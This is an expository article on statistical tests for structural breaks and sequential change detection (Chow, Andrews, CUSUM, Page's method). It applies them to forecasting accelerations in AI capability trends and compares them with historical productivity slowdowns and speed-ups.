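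The price-setting parameters moved together with inflation, probably because firms can choose when to change their prices and have more reason to do so often when inflation is high. Models of this type usually follow a scheme by Guillermo Calvo in which each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any period. If that chance is one in four each quarter, prices last a year on average. The fixed chance summarises decisions that firms made under a particular rate of inflation, much like the coefficients that Lucas criticised.

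Averaging over different people creates a further problem, even if each person's preferences are fixed. Suppose each person takes a job if it pays more after tax than some personal minimum. At an after-tax wage of $20 an hour, ten people in a town might have minimums between $20 and $21, so a $1 raise brings in ten workers. If a tax increase lowers the after-tax wage to $15, perhaps only three people have minimums between $15 and $16, so the same raise brings in three. An economist who models the town as one typical worker would conclude that the tax increase had changed that worker's willingness to work, although everyone's minimum had stayed the same.

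Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy of many different households under several tax and spending policies, then fitted a model with a single representative household to the results. The fitted model's preference and technology parameters changed with the policy. According to a later version, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, the resulting errors in policy predictions were large compared with the predictions' uncertainty ranges.

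In the toy model of AI progress, the contribution per researcher, k, is also an average of this kind. It covers people who write code, people who run experiments and people who decide what to try. AI that speeds up only coding could change k even if each type of work kept its old relationship to progress.

Hurtado, in a paper also called *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, found drift in most parameters of a modern DSGE model. Sergi reports that Hurtado also found the model would not have given policymakers of the 1970s much better advice than their Phillips curves did. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that some optimising models were less stable across changes in monetary policy than backward-looking models that fitted the data better. But Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi concluded in 2010 that parameters can shift without making a model much worse at ranking policies,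 which is what a central bank needs it to do.

Defenders of the structural approach answer that the unstable parameters were never structural. They would replace Calvo's fixed chance, for example, with a model of how firms decide when to change a price. That may well help, but the new parameters need testing too. In a 2004 study, Peter Ireland compared the years before and after Volcker's tightening and found changes even in parameters for preferences and technology. Hendry and John Muellbauer have complained that economists now use "structural" to mean "derived from optimising behaviour", when it used to mean "unchanged by shifts elsewhere in the system"; a parameter can have either property without the other.

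### Forecasting and policy analysis

DSGE models have a poor forecasting record in absolute terms. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) found that a standard DSGE model forecast inflation and economic growth very poorly. Purely statistical forecasts and professional forecasters' judgement did equally badly, so modelling the mechanism brought no clear advantage or disadvantage.

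The usual reply is that forecasting and policy analysis are different tasks. A model might correctly predict how a new tax would change investment but fail to predict next year's investment, which also depends on shocks nobody can foresee.

Edge and Gürkaynak add a more specific reason from the Great Moderation, the calm period for inflation and growth that began in the mid-1980s. A central bank that controls inflation firmly removes the predictable part of inflation's movements, so even a correct model forecasts them badly. A good thermostat does the same to the temperature in a house. The heating offsets every change in the weather that it can, and the small variations that remain are close to random. Someone who understands the heating system perfectly cannot forecast them any better than someone who always guesses 20 degrees.

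This defence works for wrong models too, as Edge and Gürkaynak acknowledge, because a wrong model can also imply that inflation is unpredictable. Forecasts from the calm years therefore can't show which model is right. To find out, we would have to compare each model's predictions with what happened after a change in policy.

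## How do statisticians find a break in past data?

Rudebusch knew when the policy rule changed in his simulated economies because he had changed it himself. Statisticians working with real data usually have to search for the date of a break, which makes them much more likely to find one that isn't there unless they require stronger evidence.

### A date fixed in advance

To check for a break at a known date, Rudebusch used the standard test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960. With some noise added, the earlier toy series, which gained 2 per period and then 4, has eight gains of 2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 4. A change in the series' slope is a change in its average gain, which here happens after the fourth period.

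A single average of 3 leaves squared gaps that add up to 12. Separate averages of 2 and 4 leave squared gaps that add up to 4. Two averages can never fit worse than one, so Chow's statistic compares the improvement with the noise that remains:

F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂)/k] / [SSE₂/(n − m)]

SSE₁ and SSE₂ are the two sums of squared gaps, k is the number of coefficients that may change, n is the number of observations and m is the number of coefficients in the two-part fit. Here F = (8/1)/(4/6) = 12. If the average gain had not changed and the noise were normal and independent, F would exceed 5.99 in 5% of series this short. Because 12 is above 5.99, Chow's test signals a break. In long series the 5% threshold falls to 3.84.

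### Searching for the date

Also in 1960, Richard Quandt suggested computing the statistic at every plausible date and taking the largest value. Splitting the eight gains after periods 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives values of 0.4, 4, 12, 4 and 6. The largest, 12, is the evidence for a break, and it puts the estimated date of the break after period 4.

Testing every date for a break gives noise many chances to look like one. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share nearly all their data, so the true increase is smaller. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how large it is. The table shows 5% thresholds for one changing coefficient in a long series. The simulated values come from the Andrews (2003) correction to *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. In *Another numerical method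 of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009) calculated the search thresholds in the last column without simulation.

| Dates searched | Simulated threshold | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.79 | 3.84 |
| Middle 50% of the sample | 7.87 | 8.04 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 8.86 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 9.90 |

The simulated thresholds are slightly low, partly because Andrews checked only a grid of dates and missed peaks that fell between those dates. Economists usually search only the middle 70% of the data for a break, because a split closer to either end would leave too few observations on one side.

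Suppose the statistic is 6. If the economist chose the date before seeing the data, 6 is well above the 5% threshold of 3.84 and counts as a break. If the economist found the date by searching the middle 70% of the data, 6 is too low even at the 10% level, where the threshold is above 7.

These thresholds also assume a long series and explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout. Every trend line violates the second assumption because its explanatory variable is time, which only increases. A common remedy is a bootstrap. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series with similar noise but no break, searches each one in the same way, and counts how many produce a peak as high as the real one.

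The long-series theory and a bootstrap can give very different results even with 50 years of data. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, searched for a break in an equation that forecasts American economic growth, using quarterly data for 1960 to 2011. According to the long-series theory, noise alone would produce a peak as high as the observed one only 0.8% of the time. With a bootstrap, the figure was 10.6%.

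In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) looked for a break in results from 17 frontier AI models. They measured how much computing each model needed, relative to human experts, to reach a given score by designing experiments. They tested for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side, then compared the highest test statistic with the highest from each of 3,000 artificial series. The highest value was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and fewer than one in a thousand artificial series matched it.

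They also measured the quality of each model's final result, however much computing it took. The test statistic for that series peaked at the same date, at 7.2. Because 12% of the artificial series matched that value, they kept a single trend line. If they had fixed the date in advance, the threshold with 17 models would have been about 3.8, and 7.2 would have looked like strong evidence of a break.

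### Several breaks

A series may break more than once. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed the standard method for this case. For any given number of breaks, the analyst chooses the dates that minimize the total squared error. The search is manageable because 20 observations contain only 210 possible unbroken stretches, and a computer can fit each one once and then look for the best combination.

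Choosing the number of breaks is harder, because each additional break improves the fit. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) recommends first testing "no break" against any number up to a maximum, such as five, and then testing whether further breaks improve the fit enough to justify including them. Starting with a test for exactly one break is risky, because it may find nothing if growth rises from 2 to 4 and later returns to 2. No single split describes that pattern well.

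A popular shortcut is to find one break, split the series there and search each part for more. This works in many models, but Casini and Perron report a 2017 proof that it can fail for breaks in a linear trend, the model most AI forecasters use.

Bai and Perron's method also gives a confidence interval for each date. The interval is narrow when the change is large relative to the noise, but for small breaks it contains the true date less often than it should. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed a more reliable interval, but it can be too wide to be useful. Hansen calculated both intervals for the American data at 90% confidence.

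| Break | Best estimate | Bai's interval | Elliott and Müller's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the random swings in growth | 1983 Q3 | 1983 Q2 to 1983 Q4 | 1980 Q4 to 1993 Q4 |
| Equation for forecasting growth | 1980 Q4 | 1979 Q2 to 1982 Q2 | 1981 Q2 to 2011 Q2 |

The break in the size of the swings is the start of the Great Moderation, when the variance fell by about two thirds. The other break is the doubtful one from the bootstrap example. Its wider interval spans 30 years and doesn't include the best estimate.

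Jaffe and Sherburn instead resampled their tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. The break was at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the resamples and at GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Letting the date vary widened their 95% interval for the doubling time after the break from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months.

### Adding up forecast errors

In 1975, Brown, Durbin and Evans published a test that doesn't require the analyst to propose a date for the break. The analyst fits a trend to the first few observations, forecasts the next one and divides the error by its expected size. The analyst then adds that observation, refits the trend and forecasts the one after. If the trend's coefficients stay the same, the errors tend to cancel and their running total, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, stays near zero. If the trend steepens, the forecasts are repeatedly too low and the total climbs.

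The test signals a break if the total crosses a boundary. At the 5% level, after j of N forecasts, the boundary is

±0.948 × (√N + 2j/√N)

With 25 forecasts, the boundary widens from about 5 at the start to 14.2 at the end. If a break after the tenth forecast makes every later error average one standard deviation, the running total of errors crosses the boundary at the 24th forecast. If the same break came after the 15th, the total would reach only about 10 and the test would miss it. Real breaks are usually harder to detect, because each refit of the model absorbs part of the change and shrinks the later errors.

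Analysts can also run a version of this test on new data as they arrive. For past data, Casini and Perron prefer tests that model the break explicitly. If a test estimates the noise as if there were no break, the estimate includes part of the break, so a larger break can be harder to detect.

### Random walks and smooth curves

The tests so far compare a straight trend with a broken one. But a series may also be a random walk with drift:

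y(t) = y(t−1) + b + e(t)

In a random walk, each shock shifts the series permanently. After an unusually high measurement, the forecaster starts again from the higher point, and the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon. If the series instead follows a stable trend line and a measurement lands 3 points above it, the next one should be closer to the line.

Economists test for a random walk by checking whether deviations from a fitted line die out. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that a single break in the trend makes the standard tests unreliable. When a straight line is fitted to a bent trend, the series stays on one side of the line for years at a time, and these long deviations look like permanent shocks. More data does not solve the problem. Perron allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash and a change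 in slope after the 1973 oil shock, and could then reject the random walk for most of the American series in the study.

Critics objected that Perron had treated these dates as known in advance, even though he chose them already knowing what had happened to the economy. Later economists therefore built versions of the test that search for the break date and use stricter thresholds.

A test can also find a break where none occurred. Most break tests assume that deviations from the trend eventually die out, but in a random walk they persist. A line with one well-placed bend may therefore fit a random walk much better than a straight line does, even though the process never changed. Analysing the gains, as in the eight-period example, avoids this problem if the series is a random walk, but wastes information if the series is a straight line plus independent noise. Casini and Perron describe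 tests that work in both cases.

Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proved that a break test will also find a break in a trend that steepens continuously, once the series is long enough. A significant result therefore shows that the growth rate was not constant, but the estimated date may not correspond to any event.

### Comparing models

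An analyst can also treat the straight and broken trends as two competing models and pick the better one. Information criteria reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. One of the most common is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Epoch AI uses to choose between a straight line and a bent one:

BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + p·ln n

Here p is the number of parameters, and analysts choose the model with the lower BIC. With 20 observations, each extra parameter adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the BIC. Suppose the best split gives the familiar statistic of 6 for a change in average. The better fit then lowers the first term by 5.75. That is more than a second average adds, but less than the 5.99 that a second average and a break date add together, so the BIC favors a break only if the analyst doesn't count the date as a parameter. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, testing for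 one more break at a time estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

Some analysts set a minimum size for the change instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for accelerations of at least twofold in AI capabilities. At the best-fitting break, in April 2024, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year, a factor of 1.95, which fell just below the threshold. The factor is more informative than whether it met the threshold, since 1.95 and 2.05 would mean nearly the same thing for a forecaster.

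Out-of-sample comparison tests models on data not used to fit them. With only the first six gains from the earlier example, an analyst would estimate a single average of 2.5, or an average of 3.5 since the break. The next two gains were 5 and 4, so the single average misses by 2.5 and 1.5, while the model with a break misses by 1.5 and 0.5. Extra parameters don't automatically improve a model's results in this test. However, the forecast from the model with a break is based on only two observations, and slightly different noise could easily have made it less accurate than the single average, even though it is the correct model.

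### Why AI series are hard to test

Most AI series are short, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the observations are evenly spaced, a slope fitted to 16 points has a standard error of about 0.05 per period. With 8 points it is 0.15, and with 4 it is 0.45. An increase in slope from 0.2 to 0.4 would therefore be too small to detect with only four points after the break. A bootstrap can correct the rate of false alarms in a short series, but it can't make up for the lack of data.

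The errors are often correlated too. Successive models from one laboratory may share data and training methods, so if one scores above the trend, the next probably will as well. If each error carries over half of the previous one, 20 observations estimate an average about as precisely as 7 independent ones. In Vera-Valdés's temperature data, correlation raised the 5% threshold for a t-statistic from 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6. For one coefficient, F is the square of t, so the equivalent F threshold rises from 3.84 to between 6.3 and 6.8. An F of 6 would then fall below the threshold even if the break date had been fixed in advance. Vera-Valdés's bootstrap preserved the correlation by keeping ten-month blocks of errors together, but a series of 17 models has very few blocks to draw from.

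Breaks in two series are weaker evidence of a real change if the series are correlated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports accelerations in the ECI in April 2024 and in METR's time horizons in October 2024, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that both may come from a shared measurement artefact.

Forecasters care most about recent breaks, which these tests are worst at finding. The usual search excludes the last 15% of the sample. Hansen describes an alternative by Andrews that compares the errors in the final few observations with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. With 20 observations and a suspected break before the last three, there are 15 earlier stretches. If the errors in just one of them are as large as those in the final three observations, the p-value is at least 1/15, or 6.7%, and the test doesn't detect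 a break at the 5% level.

Finally, each point on a chart of record-setting models is the best of several attempts. If scores scatter around a steady trend with a standard deviation of 1, the best of two releases is on average 0.56 above the trend, and the best of four is 1.03 above it. Laboratories that start releasing models twice as often therefore raise the record line even if the underlying trend stays the same. Epoch AI tries to correct for this by drawing a straight line between successive records and analysing daily values along it.

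Analysts often choose the break date after looking at the chart. If they see a bend, pick the model released at that point and run a Chow test on its release date, they have already searched every date by eye, so the threshold of 3.84 is far too low.

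## How long does it take to confirm a break while it is happening?

The tests in the previous section run once, on a finished set of data. People who follow AI progress get a new model every month or two and have to decide each time whether the trend has changed. Statisticians call this sequential monitoring. A monitor may raise a false alarm, signaling a break when none has happened. When a break does happen, the detection delay is the time from its start until a stated test confirms it. Monitors that raise fewer false alarms usually have longer detection delays.

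### Repeating a one-off test

Checking for a break by rerunning an ordinary test after each new observation raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the trend has not changed and the forecast errors are normal and independent. A 5% test of whether the errors average zero has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm if the analyst runs it once. If the analyst runs it after every observation, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% after 10 observations, 32% after 50, and 53% after 1,000.

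Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, pointed out that an analyst who keeps repeating a 5% test as new data arrive is certain to eventually find a break that doesn't exist. The total of n random errors is typically about √n in size, and the test signals a break when the total passes 1.96·√n. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the total keeps returning to nearly √(2n·ln ln n). Because ln ln n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the total eventually crosses any fixed multiple of √n.

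The remedy is a boundary that widens faster. For independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, one such boundary is

±√((n + m)·(5.99 + ln((n + m)/m)))

where m is a number the analyst picks in advance. If nothing changes, the total has at least a 95% chance of staying inside this boundary forever. With m = 10, the boundary after ten observations is 11.6, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary test.

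The wider boundary makes detection slower. If the errors average one standard deviation above zero from the start of monitoring, their expected total crosses the ordinary boundary at the 4th observation and the wider one at the 13th. If the same shift comes after 20 observations without a break, the expected total takes another 20 observations to cross the wider boundary. In simulations of their own monitoring methods, Chu and colleagues also found that the delay depended on the timing of the break, its size and the amount of noise.

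### Page's running total

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that copes better with late breaks. It keeps a running total that can never fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x is the latest forecast error, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the analyst wants to detect. The method signals a break when S passes a threshold h.

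Suppose k = 0.5, h = 3 and the errors are 0.3, −1.1, 0.8, −0.4, 1.6, 0.7, 2.0 and 1.2. S is then 0, 0, 0.3, 0, 1.1, 1.3, 2.8 and 3.5, so the alarm comes at the eighth observation, the fourth positive error in a row. Without the floor at zero, the allowance would lower the total by 0.5 per observation while the old trend held. After 20 such observations the total would be around −10, and the errors after a real break would first have to make up that deficit.

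The table shows approximate averages for k = 0.5 and normal, independent errors.

| Threshold (h) | Observations until a false alarm | Observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

With six observations a year, a threshold of 2 gives a false alarm about every six and a half years and detects the shift in about 9 months. A threshold of 4 gives a false alarm every 56 years but takes about 17 months to detect the shift. Raising the threshold h by 1 roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds only two observations to the delay.

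In 1971, Gary Lorden asked whether any method could detect a break faster than Page's. He compared methods with the same average time to a false alarm, γ, and judged each by its average delay when the data before the break are least favourable. As false alarms become very rare, the shortest possible delay approaches (ln γ)/I, where I is the information each observation carries about the change. For a shift of μ standard deviations, I is μ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Lorden proved that Page's method reaches this limit, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes his proof as the first optimality result of its kind. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the method is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard even when γ is not large, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts.

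These proofs assume that the analyst knows how the observations behave before and after the break. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that Lorden's standard is also pessimistic because it is based only on the worst history. Moshe Pollak later proposed averaging over the possible histories instead, and Page's method is close to optimal by that standard too when false alarms are rare.

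Page's method controls how often false alarms occur, whereas Chu and colleagues wanted to limit the chance of ever having one. A laboratory that would only hold a meeting after an alarm can accept a false alarm every few years. A government that would halt a training run might want the stricter guarantee and accept a longer delay in confirming a break.

### The delay for a change in slope

The errors settle at a new average after a level shift but keep growing after a slope change, so the delay in confirming a slope change requires a separate formula.

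Suppose a forecaster knows the old trend line exactly. Each model's score scatters around the trend with standard deviation σ, and n models are released each year. At a known date, the slope increases once, by δ points per year. A model released t years after that date scores, on average, δ·t points above the old line.

Later models carry more evidence, so the best test multiplies each gap by t before adding them up. If the slope has changed, the expected value of this sum is δ·Σt². Noise gives the sum a standard deviation of σ·√(Σt²). The z-score is the first divided by the second:

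z = δ·√(Σt²)/σ

If the models arrive evenly over T years, Σt² is about n·T³/3. This gives

z ≈ δ·T^(3/2)·√(n/3)/σ

and therefore

T ≈ (z·σ·√3/(δ·√n))^(2/3)

Suppose an index has been rising 15 points a year, σ is 3 points, laboratories release six frontier models a year and the forecaster requires a z-score of 3 to confirm a break. If the pace doubles, the change in pace, δ, is 15 points a year and the delay, T, is (15.6/36.7)^(2/3) = 0.56 years, or about 7 months. In that time the index gains 17 points, more than it used to gain in a year. If the pace rises by only 20%, δ is 3 and the delay is about 20 months.

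These delays are medians, because noise leaves the z-score below its expected value half the time. To have a 90% chance of confirming the break, the forecaster needs almost 9 months for the doubling and 25 months for the 20% speed-up.

Halving the noise shortens the delay by 37%, while doubling the number of releases shortens it by only 21%. Lowering the threshold to a z-score of 2 also shortens the delay, to about 5 months for a doubling, but noise alone produces a score that high in 1 of every 44 tests, compared with 1 in 740 for a score of 3.

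Several of the assumptions make these delays too short. The most important is that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly. In practice, the forecaster estimates it from L years of earlier data, so L·T/(L + T) replaces T in the formula for z. The table shows how much this changes the example.

| Data before the break | Delay for a doubling | Delay for a 20% speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend known exactly | 7 months | 20 months |
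| 4 years | 8 months | 34 months |
| 2 years | 9 months | 9.5 years |

Two years of earlier data are nearly enough to detect a doubling, but almost useless for detecting a 20% speed-up. L·T/(L + T) stays below L, the years of earlier data, however large T, the years of new data, becomes. With less than about 1.65 years of earlier data, the old slope is so uncertain that the forecaster could collect new observations forever and still not expect to reach a z-score of 3.

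The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows when the break happened. A z-score of 3 corresponds to an F of 9, just above the 5% threshold of 8.86 for a single search through the middle 70% of a long series. A forecaster who searches again after every release needs a higher threshold and so has to wait longer. Correlated errors also lengthen the delay, by up to 44% if each model's error carries over half of the previous one.

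Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009), in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, suggest that if several series break together, analysts may detect the break sooner by monitoring them jointly than by monitoring each one separately. The gain is smaller if the series share the same measurement errors.

### Gradual acceleration

A pace that climbs steadily is harder to catch than one that jumps. If the slope rises by c points a year, every year, a model that arrives after t years is only c·t²/2 above the old line. The same reasoning as before gives

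z ≈ c·T^(5/2)·√n/(2·√5·σ)

Suppose the index's growth in the example rises from 15 to 30 points a year over two years, so that c is 7.5. After six months, a new model is on average 0.9 points above the old line, compared with 7.5 points after a sudden doubling. The forecaster takes about 16 months to confirm the gradual change, instead of 7 for the sudden one. By month 16, the index is already growing by 25 points a year.

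Detection is slow because the old and new trends almost coincide in the first months. A test designed for this gradual slope change detects it only about a week earlier than a test that looks for a sudden one.

Many forecasters also refit their trend line as new data arrive, which hides gradual change. If the pace has been climbing at this rate for at least two years, and the forecaster fits a line to the latest two years of releases, the newest model will on average be only about 2 points above that line, which looks ordinary when the noise is 3 points. The next model will probably be a little high too, but by then the forecaster will have steepened the line. The forecaster can notice the climb only by keeping the old line for comparison or tracking how often the forecasts are too low.

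### Simulated accelerations

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly analysts could detect an acceleration if they had much more data. In its simulations, models improve at a steady pace until a break and faster afterwards, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at an unchanged pace. An example in the appendix has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detection method estimates every model's capability from the benchmark scores alone and fits a bent line to the estimates for frontier models. It signals an acceleration if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by more than a chosen factor.

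With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. It detected this 27% faster than when only a quarter of models sped up. Outsiders might therefore need longer to notice an acceleration confined to a few laboratories.

The delay formula gives a similar answer. For the appendix's example of 60 models a year and noise of 0.05 on an index that rises 0.55 a year, it predicts a delay of about two months. The noise in that example equals about one month of progress at the old pace, whereas in the 7-month example it equals 2.4 months of progress and there are a tenth as many models. The formula also predicts that the delay quadruples when the noise increases eightfold, and in the simulations it grew by an average factor of 4.1.

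According to the formula, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a twofold one, but in the simulations, detection times differed little between twofold, fourfold and eightfold accelerations. This may be because the method tests whether the ratio of the two slopes is large without accounting for how uncertain that ratio is. A slope fitted to a few recent models can be far too high or too low.

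Such a rule will also produce many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling, a signal should raise that probability to only 40% when the false-alarm rate is 38%. With a rate of 14%, it should rise to 64%.

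The paper therefore recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggests that sequential testing techniques might make it more reliable. The two-to-three-month figure is not comparable with a delay at a strict threshold, because a monitor that can be wrong more than a third of the time should be faster.

### Waiting for models and measurements

Laboratories use new models internally before releasing them, but the delays above are calculated as if each model's score became public as soon as the model existed. If a laboratory speeds up in January and releases its models three months after finishing them, outsiders have to add three months to the statistical delay. The models that speed up the research may themselves be unreleased. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff attributed much of their speed-up to internal models.

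Outsiders can confirm a break sooner if a laboratory gives them access, but they may not be able to publish what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about acceleration at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Other forecasters can therefore learn METR's conclusions early but can't run their own test on the same data.

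Releases are also irregular. Suppose that in the 7-month example models come out 1, 3 and 5 months after the break. The expected z-score is then about 2.5, and a model in month 7 would raise it above 3. If the laboratory holds that model back until month 10, the break can't be confirmed until then. But a single model released long enough after the break can provide nearly all the evidence. Just over 7 months after the doubling, a model is on average 9 points above the old line, which is enough for a z-score of 3 by itself.

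Even after a model is released, METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate its time horizon. METR also lacks the capacity to evaluate every model promptly, and it skips some. It added GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, to its chart in February 2026. At one point in 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Each such gap reduces n in the delay formula.

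### When models outgrow the tests

Saturated benchmarks cause a more serious delay. When the best models pass nearly every task, further improvement barely changes the score, so a real acceleration may look like a slowdown. The estimates also become much noisier because they depend on the few tasks the models still fail.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate, from a nearly saturated task suite, that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is almost 16 months of progress at the rate METR had estimated for the period since 2023, one doubling every 131 days.

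The interval implies a standard error of roughly 0.9 doublings, but this is only approximate because the interval is lopsided. If the estimate for each new model had an independent error of that size, a forecaster with six new models a year would need more than 9 months to confirm that the pace had doubled, even if the true time horizons followed the trend perfectly.

Some measurement errors do less harm because they affect all models alike. If METR overestimated every time horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.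 The analysis did not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

Harder tasks are the obvious solution to saturation, but they take time and money to produce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would require 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

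New tasks can also create an apparent break, as METR's enlarged suite did in January 2026. It has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, a 22% steeper trend. A true speed-up of about that size took 20 months to confirm in the earlier example. A forecaster therefore has to remeasure the older models on the new suite and refit the old trend before looking for a break.

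By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were warning that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Some of that work can't be checked automatically. METR, for example, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Two grades a year apart can show that models have improved, but a forecaster needs at least three to see whether the pace has changed, and many more to tell a real change from noise.

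## How long have other fields taken to recognise a break?

Economists took about six years to accept the full size of the slowdown in US productivity growth that began around 1973, and three to five years to accept the speed-up of the mid-1990s. The committee that dates American recessions took a year to announce the one that began in December 2007. Climate scientists have spent several years arguing about whether global warming has recently sped up.

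### The productivity slowdown and speed-up

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. In hindsight, *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) puts trend productivity growth at 2.9% a year until 1973, 1.3% until 1997 and 2.9% again after that. Other economists date the speed-up to 1995 or 1996. Output per hour doubles in 24 years at 2.9% growth and in 54 years at 1.3%.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that forecasters published at the time. The table shows those of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president. The earlier figures cover the whole economy and the later ones leave out farms and government.

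| Start of year | Estimated trend | Start of year | Estimated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8% | 1995 | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 2.4% | 1997 | 1.2% |
| 1977 | 2.1% | 1999 | 1.3% |
| 1979 | 1.5% | 2000 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 1.5% | 2001 | 2.3% |

Almost half of the reduction in the 1970s came in 1979, six years after the slowdown began. In the 1990s, the estimate barely moved until 2000. The Congressional Budget Office was slightly quicker, and its estimate had reached 1.8% by 1999. According to a widely held view that Kahn and Rich report, the delay in the 1970s led the Federal Reserve to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and keep interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

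The forecasters were slow to recognise the shifts because annual growth is noisy, not because they were careless. Edge and colleagues note that the shifts were about one standard deviation of annual productivity growth. If yearly growth rates vary independently around a known average, the average of n years has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations. A one-standard-deviation shift therefore takes four years to reach a z-score of 2 and nine years to reach 3.

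A simple updating rule reproduces the forecasters' behaviour well:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (this year's growth − old estimate)

This is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a signal from noise. The best value of λ depends on how much the trend typically moves in a year compared with the noise. Edge and colleagues use 0.115, which is best if the trend's typical movement is about an eighth the size of the noise.

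Suppose a forecaster believes the trend is 1.3% and growth jumps permanently to 2.9%. The estimate rises to only 1.5% after one year and to 2.0% after five. The forecaster needs almost six years to recognise half the change. With a λ of 0.22, which is within the range of published estimates, recognising half the change takes less than three years, but the forecaster also overreacts more to temporary surges.

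Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, reports that the rule also tracked professional forecasters over the two decades after he and his colleagues developed it.

Formal break tests were not much more decisive. Edge and colleagues tested for a single break using data up to 2003, and got a p-value of about 10% for the nonfarm business sector and about 1% when they included farms. Testing for only one break may explain part of the weakness, since productivity growth had slowed and then recovered. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, looked only at manufacturers of durable goods, including computer makers. He found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996, but weaker evidence of earlier ones.

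### Adding other series

The updating rule is designed for a trend that moves a little every year, so it is slow to detect a rare, large jump. In *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich (2003) instead assumed that trend growth switches occasionally between a high and a low rate, and calculated the probability of each state from the data.

They also added data on pay and consumer spending. In standard growth theory, output, pay and consumer spending, each divided by hours worked, share the same long-run trend. Each series has some noise of its own, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to be real. Productivity data alone were not enough to tell whether growth had returned to the high state, even with a second series to control for the business cycle. With the added series, the probability of high growth was 45% using data up to the second quarter of 1998, 63% one quarter later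 and above 90% by early 1999.

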